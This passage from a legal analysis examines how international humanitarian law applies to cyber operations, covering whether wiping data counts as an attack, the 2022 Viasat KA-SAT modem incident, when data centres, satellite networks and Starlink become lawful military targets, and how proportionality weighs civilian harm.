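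The argument against treating data as an object is mostly linguistic. The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes an object as something visible and tangible, and data are neither. Israel and Denmark take this view, though Denmark adds that an operation on data may still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. Costa Rica takes the opposite view, arguing in its national position on the UN's Cyber Policy Portal that digital societies depend on medical, tax, social security and electoral records, and that deleting them may hurt civilians more than physical destruction would. The ICRC's website still lists both civilian data and disruption without physical damage as open questions, but the ICRC warns that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would open a serious gap in the law.

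Biggio and Kastelic find eleven states with a stated view on whether data are objects. Seven, including Austria, Costa Rica, Colombia, France and Germany, hold that they are, Israel and Denmark hold that they are not, and two want further study. Slovenia should be added to the states that do not treat data as objects, because it says so in its paper. It also accepts that lost function can amount to an attack. On its view, wiping the software that runs a power station might therefore be an attack, but wiping the records of a land registry would not in itself be one. It does forbid tampering with data where this would endanger medical services or impartial humanitarian organisations.

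Biggio and Kastelic use a hypothetical attack on data centres to show that treating data as objects can restrict bombing as well as hacking. If only the building and its servers are objects, only they can be military objectives. If files are objects too, the lawful target may be limited to the military files, and an attacker who could gain a similar advantage by deleting them may have to do that instead of bombing the building.

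Liivoja traces the uncertainty to data becoming extremely valuable, which the drafters of 1977 could hardly have predicted. A new treaty is unrealistic for now, and Liivoja expects the law to develop instead through operational guidance, national legislation and published positions.

### What protects civilians below the threshold

An operation that does not count as an attack is still subject to law, but the rules that apply to it are less certain and protect civilians less than the rules on attacks do.

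Biggio and Kastelic state that operations short of attack must still be directed only at military objectives, with exceptions such as espionage and psychological operations. Yet in their data-centre scenario they conclude that, on the narrow readings of attack and data, the rules of distinction would not limit an operation that only deletes files. The treaty's wording helps to explain this inconsistency. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives, while Article 52's ban on targeting civilian objects applies to attacks. If "operations" means violent operations, the same dispute about violence arises under Article 48.

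The main safeguard is the duty in Article 57(1) to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects, which covers military operations generally, including those that are not attacks. Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* that the duty extends to intelligence work and data collection in support of combat, and that it protects against a broad range of dangers, including invasions of privacy. In one of his examples, an occupying army breaches the duty by collecting personal data on the population without basic security, so that the data predictably leak.

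Scholars dispute how firmly the duty binds states outside the Protocol. Lubin considers it unquestionably customary law, citing the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's finding in *Kupreškić* that no state appeared to contest it. Schmitt thinks its customary status is an open question and its meaning is uncertain in concrete situations. Lubin concedes part of this, since the wording was a difficult compromise among the drafters. The tribunal's finding makes it hard to deny that some such duty exists. Israel, which never joined the Protocol, accepts a similar duty. Its position, also on the Cyber Policy Portal, is that armed forces must consider the danger to civilians in all military operations and cannot blatantly disregard harmful effects on them.

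The duty of constant care is nonetheless a weak substitute for proportionality. Proportionality prohibits a commander from launching an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Constant care requires the commander to consider civilians and avoid harm that is easily avoidable, but it sets no level of harm at which an operation becomes unlawful. A commander who has seriously considered civilians and found no less harmful option can plausibly argue that they complied, whether the operation shuts down a thousand civilian connections or a million.

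Some other rules fill parts of the gap. Medical services, humanitarian relief and objects indispensable to civilian survival have special protection, which Colombia regards as applying to every type of operation. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", an electronic counterpart of the red cross, to mark the computer systems of medical units. The NATO centre tested a version in an exercise in 2025. The emblem would only mark existing protection, and not every hospital or health database qualifies for it. The United States also applies the old rule that an army may destroy or seize enemy property only if the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Egan noted that this rule covers cyber operations below the threshold of attack. It could matter a good deal for wipers, though *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* calls the rules on destruction and seizure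 overlooked.

### The Viasat modems

If only physical damage counts, wiping the modems was probably not an attack, since Viasat reported that no component was harmed. On Israel's approach, the replacement modems Viasat sent out would not change this, because how a victim deals with a loss does not affect whether there was damage. Foreseeable indirect harm could still make the operation an attack, for example if the hackers should have expected people to die because emergency services lost their connections. But there is little evidence that emergency services were disrupted, and Enercon's wind turbines kept generating power.

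Supporting a ground invasion is not enough to bring the wiper operation under the rules on attacks. Zavorotko describes the operation as supporting fire for the invasion, and observes that the applicable rules may differ when a cyber operation forms part of a kinetic attack. Her account suggests that if the wiper was one component of the opening strikes, the rules on attacks would govern it whatever it did to the modems. But armies routinely jam radios ahead of an offensive, and according to Schöndorf nobody has treated that as an attack. No public evidence links the disabling of the modems to any particular strike.

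Under the replacement reading, whether the operation was an attack depends on the disputed repairs. Harrison Dinniss, writing two months after the event, thought that it would unquestionably have been an attack if the modems had needed replacing. Viasat maintained that it had replaced them because that was efficient, and she concluded that, if so, none of the cyber operations recorded in Ukraine up to then met the test. Later accounts mostly support the company. Rob Joyce of the NSA said that the modems had to go back to the factory, but reloading a modem's memory there does not replace a part. The thousands of modems that reportedly never came back into use could be an exception.

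What happened in the workshops is only indirect evidence, because the test concerns what one could expect beforehand. Someone who releases a wiper as crude as AcidRain has no good reason to assume that a factory reset will undo the damage. A prosecutor could therefore argue that ruined hardware was foreseeable, even though most of the modems were recoverable. Zavorotko calls the operation a clear breach of the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which presupposes that it was an attack, but she does not test it against the Green Paper's requirement of new parts.

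If loss of functionality is enough, wiping the modems was an attack under nearly every version of the reading. It meets France's condition because someone had to reinstall the software or supply a new modem, and Costa Rica sets no such condition. Slovenia's wording leaves room for doubt, because few of the documented consequences were devastating, although tens of thousands of connections failed, some for weeks. The flood of requests against Viasat's servers resembles jamming, and both France and Harrison Dinniss put operations that only block access below the threshold. The campaign may therefore have included both an attack and an operation that fell short of one.

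Harrison Dinniss keeps the requirement of "damage" and considers it met for the purposes of Article 49. Many customers could not fix their modems and were offline for weeks, and restoring a modem meant rebuilding or resetting it, which is more than turning a switch back on. Her account seems the most convincing, since it respects the treaty's wording and matches how people talk about other appliances that have to be sent away for repair. Treating data as objects would support the same conclusion more directly, because the wiper plainly destroyed the modems' software. But the states that want data protected have mostly been concerned with records, such as medical files and bank accounts, and have said little about the code inside a modem.

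Even on the narrowest reading of "attack", the planners who sent AcidRain across a shared commercial network owed civilians constant care. They would have breached this modest duty if they never asked who else was using the network, but there is no public record of whether they asked.

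## When a commercial network or data centre becomes a lawful target

If disabling a modem or a server is an attack, the attacker may aim only at a military objective. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, the target must make an effective contribution to military action, and disabling it must offer a definite military advantage. This test is harder to apply to a commercial network than to a bridge because an army's use of the network is hard to see and can often be moved elsewhere. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin warn in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* that armies often justify attacks on schools, hospitals and electrical facilities by claiming that fighters use them. That claim does not by itself satisfy either part of the test.

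### Nature, location, purpose and use

An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Nature means its inherent character, which is why a military aircraft remains a lawful target in its hangar. Location means that the place itself matters to the fighting. Commercial systems seldom qualify by nature or location, though Moffet and Travers suggest in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that a data centre inside a secured military area could be an exception because of its location.

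Most of the experts behind a well-known manual on air and missile warfare thought that power plants, railways and transmission equipment could become military "by nature" in some circumstances. A group of international lawyers unanimously rejected this in the International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), and classed such objects under "use" instead. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer from July 2026, explains that the classification matters because military status based on nature is permanent, while status based on use or purpose can lapse. A data centre that hosted an army's files becomes a civilian object again once the army stops using it, unless there is good reason to expect the army to return.

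Commercial systems therefore usually become targets through their present use or their purpose, meaning the enemy's intended future use. According to Just Security's March analysis of data centres, the threshold for an effective contribution to military action is fairly low. Storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would meet it. Keeping personnel records for the civilian park rangers employed by the United States Army Corps of Engineers would not. The share of civilian use makes no difference at this stage, so a data centre with one military tenant among thousands can meet the threshold.

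Lawyers disagree about how close the link to the fighting must be. The International Law Association's group requires a "proximate nexus", whereas under the Pentagon's law of war manual the contribution need not be direct or proximate. A server that helps to select targets would meet both standards, but one that handles the army's payroll might meet only the Pentagon's.

### Why a contract is not enough

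An army's contract with a cloud company does not show which of the company's buildings, if any, the army's work runs in. Amazon has over 900 data centres in more than 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers, and its share of a Pentagon cloud contract cannot make all of them lawful targets. According to Just Security, what matters is whether the particular object attacked serves the military or certainly will.

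The International Law Association's group discusses the Falklands war of 1982, when the British government had issued an order entitling it to requisition merchant ships. Ships that carried troops were plainly military objectives. But the order did not make any other merchant ship a military objective by purpose unless an attacker could determine that the government was going to take that particular ship. Similarly, a framework contract for cloud services is evidence that a particular data centre is a military objective only when the attacker has information tying the army's plans to that site.

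Alcala and Nasu, who teach law at West Point, take a wider view in *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), published on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. They argue that if an army owns the equipment in a data centre, or has a contract for its military use, that can be enough to show that it intends to use it. They add that servers with capabilities suited to military work could qualify as targets even if no army is using them. The Pentagon's manual gives this some support because it defines purpose to include "possible" future use, while the British and Australian manuals refer only to intended use.

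Alcala and Nasu are right that an attacker need not wait until a data centre holds military data. A contract that names a site and a starting date is good evidence of purpose. Their argument from capability is much weaker. Almost any large data centre could run an army's software, and if that capability were enough, the enemy's whole computing industry would be open to attack as soon as war began. Both the International Law Association's group and Just Security's primer reject mere capacity for military use as a basis for attack. Alcala and Nasu also caution against presuming that such infrastructure is a lawful target.

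### How much doubt forbids an attack

Article 52 also says that if there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. France and the Czech Republic apply this presumption to computer systems. The *Tallinn Manual* instead permits a finding of military use only after a careful assessment, wording that France declined to follow. According to the positions collected by CCDCOE, Germany requires a careful assessment first and applies the presumption if substantive doubts remain.

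The United States has changed its position the most. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained a presumption that objects are protected, partly because such a presumption might demand a degree of certainty that war does not allow. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that the Pentagon announced a revision in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) treats the change as reversing the longstanding American position.

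None of these formulas sets a percentage. The International Law Association's group asks whether a reasonable commander, using all available sources, would find the information reliable enough, rather than requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt as a criminal court would. Bombing on mere suspicion is unlawful. Between mere suspicion and proof beyond reasonable doubt, Just Security describes a sliding scale, with the required certainty depending partly on the target's value and on how many civilians would suffer from a mistake. On that approach, an attacker would need better information about a data centre that might run a city's hospitals than about an isolated relay mast.

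Before striking a building, an attacker must resolve the doubt about whether an army uses it. The attacker cannot strike it to find out, although Iranian state television gave something close to that explanation for the strikes in the Gulf. Cloud companies guard the information an attacker needs, but the rule still applies. The attacker may be able to get that information by breaking into the network, since an intrusion that only copies information is not an attack.

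### Backup copies and spare routes

An object that contributes to military action is still protected if destroying or disabling it would give the attacker no definite military advantage. This condition seldom matters for an ammunition depot, but it matters a good deal for computer networks because they are designed to keep working when parts fail.

Commentators disagree about how far redundancy protects a system. The International Law Association's group notes that data reroute automatically when a cable or router fails, so one could argue that destroying it brings no military advantage. Alcala and Nasu likewise think that destroying one of several servers holding the same satellite images might not bring enough advantage. Just Security, however, concludes that destroying one copy of the data in a data centre usually still offers a definite advantage, though a small one because the enemy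 can get the data elsewhere.

The wording of the treaty favours the second view. "Definite" means concrete and perceptible rather than speculative, and the drafters considered "substantial" but did not adopt it. An army that loses one of three copies has less protection against the next failure, and its staff may have to redirect software and check what they have lost. These effects are modest but real. If traffic moves to another cable in a fraction of a second and nobody in the enemy's headquarters notices, there may be no perceptible effect, and the argument from redundancy succeeds.

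Whether a data centre is a lawful target also depends on what its equipment does. Copying files to another continent is easy, but powerful processors close to the fighting are scarce, and an army may not find replacements when it needs them. A data centre that runs an army's AI software is therefore usually a more valuable target than one that only stores its files. If engineers trained the software there before the war and the army now runs it elsewhere, bombing the data centre gains nothing. Some networks have no alternative route. The International Law Association's group gives the example of a company network with no connection to the internet.

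Attackers can also strike several copies of the same data together. The British and German military manuals allow them to consider the advantage from an attack as a whole when deciding whether something is a military objective. The group stresses that the "attack as a whole" is a finite operation, not the entire war. An attacker who destroys all three sites holding a set of files in one night could therefore count the joint effect, but one who destroys a single site could not rely on a vague hope of destroying the others later. A smaller advantage also justifies less civilian harm.

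### The whole system or its parts

Another dispute is over what counts as the "object". If it is an entire network, one military user could expose every customer's equipment to attack, but if each device is a separate object, most of the network stays protected.

The International Law Association's group starts from physical structures, treating each building as a separate object and drawing its limits as narrowly as is reasonably possible. A school with five buildings is therefore five objects, even though people call it one school, and soldiers sleeping in one building do not make the other four lawful targets. Just Security's primer applies the same reasoning to sectors and networks, so an attacker cannot declare a country's transport network a military objective and then bomb any bridge it chooses.

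When a single structure has mixed use, such as a block of flats with a command post on one floor, most of the group held that the whole building becomes a military objective. A minority, whose view the primer endorses, would treat the rest as civilian if the attacker can identify and strike only the military part. The group objected that the building's status would then depend on who was attacking it, and that armies with precise weapons would face stricter rules than armies without them. This objection is sensible. The attacker's abilities already matter under the rules on precautions, which require only what is feasible.

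States that have addressed computer networks tend to favour assessing their parts separately. Costa Rica wants the assessment of what is a lawful target made at the "lowest level practically possible", meaning each computer, cable or router that can be separated from the system. Austria holds that an attack on a target with military and civilian components must, where feasible, be directed only at the military ones. The two positions often lead to the same result, but Costa Rica's defines the target more narrowly, while Austria's depends more on what is feasible.

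A satellite is the clearest case of a single object. Many satellites carry several payloads, or sets of instruments, for different customers. Intelsat-22, for example, carries one communications payload for the Australian armed forces and others for media companies and network providers on several continents. Nasu (2022), in *Targeting a Satellite*, sees a strong argument for treating the whole craft as one object, because every payload depends on the same frame, power supply and steering. Beaulieu (2023) also argues that, on accepted interpretations, a satellite is either a civilian object or a military objective, not both.

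A modem network is a collection of thousands of boxes in different buildings. The boxes belong to different people, and each works or fails separately. The satellite and control centre that the customers share may be military objectives if an army depends on them, but a baker's modem contributes nothing to the army's communications.

Commentators disagree about how to classify a data centre with rented servers. Just Security treats the building and the servers fixed inside it as a single military objective if an army uses part of it. Alcala and Nasu would assess the building, the equipment and the data separately. Moffet and Travers are stricter, concluding that a physical strike on a centre with both military and civilian servers risks being indiscriminate because explosives cannot hit only the military machines. Their conclusion holds if each server is a separate object. If the whole building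 is one military objective, the strike has a lawful target, and the question becomes whether the harm to other customers is excessive.

Even treating each server separately does not always separate military from civilian uses, because cloud software can run an army's program and a bakery's bookkeeping on the same machine. Costa Rica's test divides infrastructure only down to the physical device. The program and the bookkeeping can be separate objects only if data or software count as objects, and states disagree about whether they do.

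### Networks that help to pay for the war

The American interpretation of "effective contribution" is wider than most. The Pentagon's manual extends it to objects that support the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The standard example is oil for export, which can fund the enemy's military even if its forces never use the oil. An attacker might use the same reasoning to justify striking a data centre that processes payments for those exports, or a telephone company whose profits are a large source of state revenue.

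Most states and commentators reject this view. Nearly every productive business pays taxes or earns foreign currency, so the argument would make much of an economy targetable. The military advantage is also uncertain, because lost revenue affects soldiers' equipment only after passing through markets, budgets and procurement decisions. The International Law Association's group found no basis for the American view in existing law. It also did not accept that states outside the Protocol have more latitude, since the customary definition is the same as the treaty's. The group called American practice inconsistent because Washington condemned the sinking of neutral oil tankers in the Iran–Iraq war, although both sides could have said that they were cutting off the enemy's income. Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, has nevertheless documented a reportedly long-standing practice of striking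 war-sustaining targets, by the United States and others.

The critics have the better argument, but the dispute affects fewer attacks than it might seem to. Under either view, a refinery that supplies the army is a target, and so is a telephone network that carries military orders. The American position matters when an object's only link to the fighting is the money it provides. A related argument, that cutting off a population's internet offers a military advantage because it may push the government to negotiate, fails for a similar reason. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal that ruled on claims from the war between those countries, described pressure to end a conflict as an evident military advantage. The group rejected this reasoning because it would allow a purely political advantage to count as a military one.

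### Starlink and companies from countries not at war

Starlink raises the problems of both redundancy and foreign ownership. SpaceX, an American company, runs it as a commercial internet service with more than 10,000 satellites in low orbit and customers in over 150 countries and territories. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Starlink*, Ukrainian forces use it as their primary means of communication and to operate drones. CRASL's *Reflecting on Russia's Statement Considering Commercial Satellites as Military Targets* considers Starlink civilian by nature, location and purpose, so its status depends on its use. Stanford Law School's *How Silicon Valley's Satellites Can Be Targeted* (2025) concludes that Russia may lawfully attack the satellites that support Ukrainian operations, regardless of their civilian functions or who pays for them.

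In *Can Starlink Satellites Be Lawfully Targeted?*, published in Articles of War in 2022, Tara Brown, a squadron leader who taught at the US Naval War College, thought the constellation was a valid military objective as a whole. It then had just over 2,000 working satellites, and Brown found it difficult to see a definite advantage in destroying one that SpaceX could quickly replace. This seems to conflict with the rule that an attacker must assess each object separately. The two can be reconciled if each satellite attacked carries Ukrainian military traffic, or is about to, and the attacker counts the advantage from the whole operation. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth in about an hour and a half, so most of the constellation may serve Ukraine at one time or another.

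An attack large enough to offer an advantage would also be indiscriminate, Brown argues, because destroying the constellation would scatter so much debris that other satellites could no longer avoid it. The ground terminals would be easier to justify as targets, since a terminal in a Ukrainian trench has an obvious military use and its loss leaves other customers connected. But about 10,000 terminals had reached Ukraine by then, and they were probably too scattered to find and destroy. SpaceX is also building Starshield, a separate military system, but it has only about 200 satellites and still relies on Starlink.

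US companies' satellites are not protected from attack merely because the United States is not a party to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Under targeting law, whether an object may be attacked depends on what it does, whoever owns it. Nasu concludes that a third state's space objects have the same protection as any civilian object, and lose it in the same way, by contributing effectively to a warring state's operations. The law of neutrality, which governs relations between warring states and those that stay out, mainly protects a neutral state's territory, government ships and military aircraft. Private ships and aircraft do not share that status, and Nasu sees no reason why private satellites should.

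Denmark disagrees in part. Its military manual forbids attacks on infrastructure that neutral states own, including in outer space. As worded, this rule would not cover Starlink, which belongs to a company. Nasu also points out that neutral status would bring duties that states with satellites might not want. A neutral state must prevent warring states from making military use of what it controls, so the United States might have to cut off Ukraine's armed forces from Starlink. A 1907 Hague convention makes an exception for telegraph and telephone cables and wireless equipment, but it is debatable whether the exception extends to satellites.

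Space law also connects Starlink to the United States. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise. Niiles (2026), in *Dual-Use Satellites and the Law of Armed Conflict*, sees a contradiction when one state's army makes a satellite a target by using it, while space law ties the satellite's operation to another state that may have had no say in that use. An attack on the satellite could therefore widen the war.

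The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Article VI identifies the state that must answer if a company's space activity breaches international law but does not make the satellite part of that state's territory or armed forces. Nasu notes that a satellite, unlike a ship, does not gain a nationality through registration, and that damage to a third state's satellite does not by itself make that state a party to the war. Under the UN Charter, the state of registry might still claim that it was the victim of an unlawful use of force and, if the damage was grave enough, that it had a right to defend itself. A Russian strike could therefore comply with targeting law and still start a conflict with the United States.

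There is also some doubt about how far targeting law applies in orbit. Alcala and Nasu think its rules clearly apply where an attack would foreseeably cause death or damage on Earth, but warn against assuming they apply to everything else in space. The International Law Association's group, however, considers it widely accepted that the rules apply in outer space.

### Whether KA-SAT was a military objective

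Whether KA-SAT was a lawful target has to be decided separately for each device, because the network was not a single target. This also depends on the assumption that wiping a modem was an attack.

The modems that Ukrainian army units used for military communications were probably lawful targets. Kerttunen and colleagues report that both the military and the police used affected modems, and think the army likely needed them for smart weapons and for coordinating different kinds of forces. Victor Zhora said satellite links were only a backup, but a backup still contributes to military action, and cutting it on the morning of an invasion, when missiles might destroy the main lines, gives the attacker a concrete advantage. The United States government believed that Russia meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, according to a statement quoted by the CyberPeace Institute.

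Police modems would be lawful targets only if the police were fighting or passing on military information. The modems of Ukrainian households and businesses were civilian objects, even though they used the same satellite as the army. If the attackers were unsure whether a particular modem was civilian, they had to presume it was.

The modems in Germany, France and other European countries are an easier case. Nothing suggests that Ukrainian forces used them, and an internet connection in a French village or a link to a German wind turbine did not contribute to Ukraine's defence. Russia could call these modems military objectives only by treating the entire network as one object, which the rule on separate structures does not allow.

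The attackers sent AcidRain to the modems through the management system, and wiping a modem in France did nothing to disable one in Kyiv. If they chose the modems outside Ukraine, they directed an attack at civilian objects, and if they could not separate those modems from the Ukrainian ones, their method was indiscriminate. In either case, a large military advantage in Ukraine would not make the attack on those modems lawful. The American statement described the effects outside Ukraine as "spillover", which instead suggests unintended damage of the kind that the proportionality rule covers.

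After the army's own modems, the management network is the part of the system most likely to qualify as a military objective. Whoever controlled its servers could cut off every Ukrainian unit that relied on the service. The treaty's definition covers capture as well as destruction, and the intruders in effect captured part of the system. The servers would keep that status even though many civilians also depended on them, but it would not extend to everything the servers controlled. Similarly, an army that seizes an enemy telephone exchange may cut the enemy's lines but may not destroy the subscribers' telephones.

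The servers' location was also a legal problem, because the management centre was in Turin and Italy was not a party to the war. Warring states must respect neutral territory, even if equipment there serves their enemy. Nasu accepts that a state acting in lawful self-defence might be justified in disrupting its adversary's access to a ground station in a third country. Russia can hardly rely on that argument, since the UN General Assembly condemned its invasion as aggression within a week.

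## How civilian harm is weighed against military advantage

Even when an army attacks a lawful target, such as an enemy unit's satellite modems, the rule of proportionality limits the harm it may cause to civilians. The rule, found in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I and in customary law, prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete ...". It matters for the KA-SAT attack only if the attackers were targeting Ukrainian military communications and the other losses were incidental, because no military advantage could justify targeting civilian modems.

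### What the attacker could expect

The words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to the time before the attack, so a court may not judge the attack with hindsight. In *Humanity on the final frontier*, Kuplic and Sawmiller (2024), legal advisers at US Space Command, link this principle to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in the Second World War. An American tribunal at Nuremberg had evidence that the destruction was unnecessary, but held that it had to judge the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. When Canada joined the Protocol, it declared that nobody may judge a commander's decision on information that came to light afterwards.

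The attacker's assessment must be reasonable as well as honest. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Gillard (2018) adds in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that this is a minimum, and that attackers who know more must use what they know. This matters for cyber operations because intruders who have spent time inside a network may know more about its users than a pilot knows about the people in a building.

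Gillard breaks "may be expected to cause" into two conditions. The harm would not have happened without the attack, and a reasonable person in the attacker's place could have foreseen it. She makes one exception to the first condition, for harm that someone else inflicts and that does not arise from the attack's physical effects. If the enemy executes civilians in revenge for an attack, the attacker does not have to count those deaths. But if the attack damages a waterworks and international sanctions keep out the spare parts, the attacker must count the resulting illness and deaths, even though the sanctions made them worse.

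Harm can be foreseeable without being likely. On Gillard's reading, an attacker may not leave harm out of the assessment simply because it is uncertain, but its probability affects how much weight it receives. A one-in-ten chance of killing fifty people must therefore be included, though it carries less weight than fifty certain deaths.

### Which advantages count

The ICRC's 1987 commentary takes "concrete and direct" to mean that the advantage must be substantial and relatively close. No such limit applies to the harm, and states at the conference that drafted the Protocol rejected proposals to count only civilian losses in the immediate vicinity of the target.

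The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* describes a meeting where experts discussed an attack on a power station that supplies an enemy command post as well as homes and hospitals. If the command post had generators, one expert thought, destroying the station would bring a smaller advantage, but still some. Another thought it would bring no concrete and direct advantage, since the post would go on working and the attacker would have to do something else to stop it. The experts also thought the advantage would shrink if other command posts could take over, unless the attacker planned to disable them all, in which case the attacker would have to count the civilian harm from all those attacks together.

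UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary on the Gulf strikes from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, takes a different approach to data centres, holding that an attacker must assess the advantage of destroying one independently of any backup arrangements. This is hard to reconcile with a test based on what the attacker expects to gain, because an attacker who knows that the enemy keeps the same files at two other sites expects to gain less from hitting the first.

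Most of the ICRC's experts would not count prestige or a morale boost as military advantage, such as insurgents might gain by briefly capturing a famous fort. Some accepted a psychological effect if it was immediate and local, as when a commander reasonably believes that an attack will make an enemy unit surrender. By the same reasoning, a cyberattack that only embarrasses an enemy government yields no military advantage to weigh against civilian harm. Disrupting Ukrainian command would count as an advantage for Russia even though Russia was the aggressor, because IHL applies equally to both sides.

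### When harm is excessive

Military manuals mostly illustrate "excessive" with easy cases. A Belgian manual says that bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city would be excessive, and a Canadian one says that an air strike on an ammunition dump would not be if the only civilian nearby were a farmer ploughing a field. For cases in between, the ICRC's 1987 commentary allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", provided they act in good faith.

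Courts have added little guidance. The few cases have mostly been criminal prosecutions, which apply a stricter test of whether the harm was clearly excessive. The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges found that Croatian forces had used excessive force in shelling a residential area where they believed the Serb leader Milan Martić to be. The appeal judges rejected the finding because the trial judges had not properly assessed the military advantage. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor decided not to bring charges over a NATO air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen in Afghanistan, considering that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate. These cases concern deaths from shells and bombs, and they don't establish how many lost internet connections would be excessive.

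Planners of bombing raids have tools for forecasting harm. The American method combines data on a weapon's explosive weight, fragmentation and accuracy with maps and information about building materials and when people are likely to be present. It estimates casualties and damage, but the commander still has to decide whether they would be excessive. According to Kuplic and Sawmiller, the method does not cover satellites in orbit, and the American armed forces have no standard equivalent for cyber operations or jamming. Commanders have instructions to consider developing their own.

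### Damage and inconvenience

Article 51 lists death, injury and damage to civilian objects as the civilian harm to be weighed. The ICRC's experts agreed that inconvenience, stress and fear do not count, and the Pentagon's law of war manual also excludes "temporary disruptions to civilian life". One expert also excluded the loss of air conditioning in a very hot country and being unable to use social networks. Just Security similarly concludes that, in its strikes on Amazon's data centres, Iran would not have had to count the trouble people in Dubai had reaching their bank accounts unless this led to physical consequences, such as severe hunger.

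Economic loss counts only in limited ways. Most of the experts would give more weight to destroying a market trader's shop than an abandoned garage, because the shop is somebody's livelihood. The experts broadly agreed that a general decline in business during a battle does not count, and some would not require a commander to estimate the trader's future earnings. They disagreed about whether illness counts as injury, although all of them would count deaths from disease that the attacker could foresee.

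The most important uncertainty for cyber operations is whether loss of functionality counts as damage or only as inconvenience. States disagree on this when deciding whether an operation is an attack, and the question arises again in proportionality assessments because the proportionality rule also uses the word "damage". The *Tallinn Manual* accepts that loss of functionality can sometimes count as damage in a proportionality assessment, but Just Security regards the point as unsettled. A state that recognises only physical damage would usually not treat wiping a server as an attack. If it bombed the server instead, which is plainly an attack, it could still leave customers' loss of service out of the proportionality assessment.

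Most of the ICRC's experts thought that an attacker may not discount harm because somebody is likely to repair it. An attacker that planned to make the repair itself might lose the ground where it was needed or change its mind, and neither would make the earlier attack unlawful. On this view, an attacker that disables a company's modems may not assume that the company will send out new ones. A few experts would take a well-founded expectation of prompt repair into account, but only for knock-on harm. They would apply the same reasoning to the advantage, so if the enemy will restore a dual-use object within a week, the attacker gains only a week's interruption.

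### When the attacker cannot see who depends on a network

Blast and fragments harm people near a bomb, but a network failure can harm people hundreds of kilometres away. Military manuals and commentators increasingly accept that an attacker must count such knock-on harm, and disagree mainly about how remote it can be and still count.

One of the ICRC's experts would count only harm that follows from the attack in a single step. Several others replied that the treaty requires the military advantage to be direct but places no such condition on the harm. In an extreme example, one expert imagined a navy sinking a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Oil prices rise, a distant government can no longer afford to subsidise bread, and poor people there die of malnutrition. The expert did not think the commander had to consider those deaths.

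The Pentagon's manual counts a narrower range of harms. It includes "immediate or direct harms" that the attacker can foresee and excludes remote ones, because unrelated events may intervene and because the party controlling the population has the main responsibility for protecting it. However, if destroying a power plant would cut electricity to a hospital and patients would die very soon afterward, the manual requires the attacker to count those deaths. That example involves two steps, so the American rule is broader in practice than the word "direct" suggests.

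Kuplic and Sawmiller test the American rule on a hypothetical commercial satellite. The enemy's air force controls armed drones over some of the satellite's frequencies. The satellite's operator leases others to a communications company, which resells capacity to a second company, which serves anyone willing to pay. The signals are encrypted, and the second company will not disclose its customer list but advertises that its customers include government agencies, aid organisations and oil and gas firms. About 60 per cent of the area served is international waters or neutral territory. The attacker wants to jam every frequency at once.

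Jamming of this kind is not an attack in the American view, so the authors consider most of its consequences under Pentagon policy, which goes further than the law requires. They conclude that even under that policy, a legal adviser would probably disregard nearly all of them. The companies' lost business would be too remote, and the effects on the unnamed agencies and aid organisations too speculative. Damage to oil and gas equipment that depends on a satellite link would count only if the attacker could expect it as a direct result.

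This is reasonable for long chains of events, such as a diesel shortage that delays food deliveries, but much less convincing for the first step. The attacker may not know which aid organisations use the satellite, but does know that some do and that jamming every frequency will cut them off. The ICRC's experts discussed a similar case, in which a commander knows that a hospital has a week's fuel for its generators but not whether more will arrive. The expert who raised it could not say how to measure the effects but thought the commander had to consider them. According to the meeting report, planners may not disregard expected harm merely because they cannot estimate its extent precisely.

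Planners can also learn from earlier wars what harm to expect. The attacks on Iraq's electricity supply in 1991 showed how much harm power cuts could do to civilians. In 2003 the American-led coalition aimed at switching stations, which are easier to repair than power stations, though perhaps only as a matter of policy rather than legal obligation. The 2022 attack on the KA-SAT satellite network should also have changed what planners expect. It wiped satellite modems and cut thousands of wind turbines off from their operator, an effect a planner might previously have found fanciful.

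Commanders must actively look for information that is reasonably available. The experts cited cyber warfare as a field where it is generally agreed that commanders need specialist advice. An attacker targeting a data centre may have to work with estimates. A large commercial data centre near a city probably serves hospitals, banks and public offices, and an attacker who cannot find out which ones should still assume that some depend on it.

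### Civilians outside the warring states

Harm to civilians counts in the proportionality assessment regardless of their nationality or who controls the place where they live. Gillard finds no real dispute about this. When United Nations investigators examined a Syrian government air strike that had damaged a water spring, they considered people in both government and opposition territory.

The same reasoning protects civilians in non-belligerent states. Article 51 refers to civilians without qualification, and Article 49 applies the Protocol's rules on attacks "in whatever territory conducted". A household in Germany that lost its internet connection therefore counts as much as one in Ukraine. This greatly increases the civilian harm to be weighed in an attack on a satellite network, which may cover dozens of countries while the fighting takes place in one.

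### Whether the civilian part of a target counts

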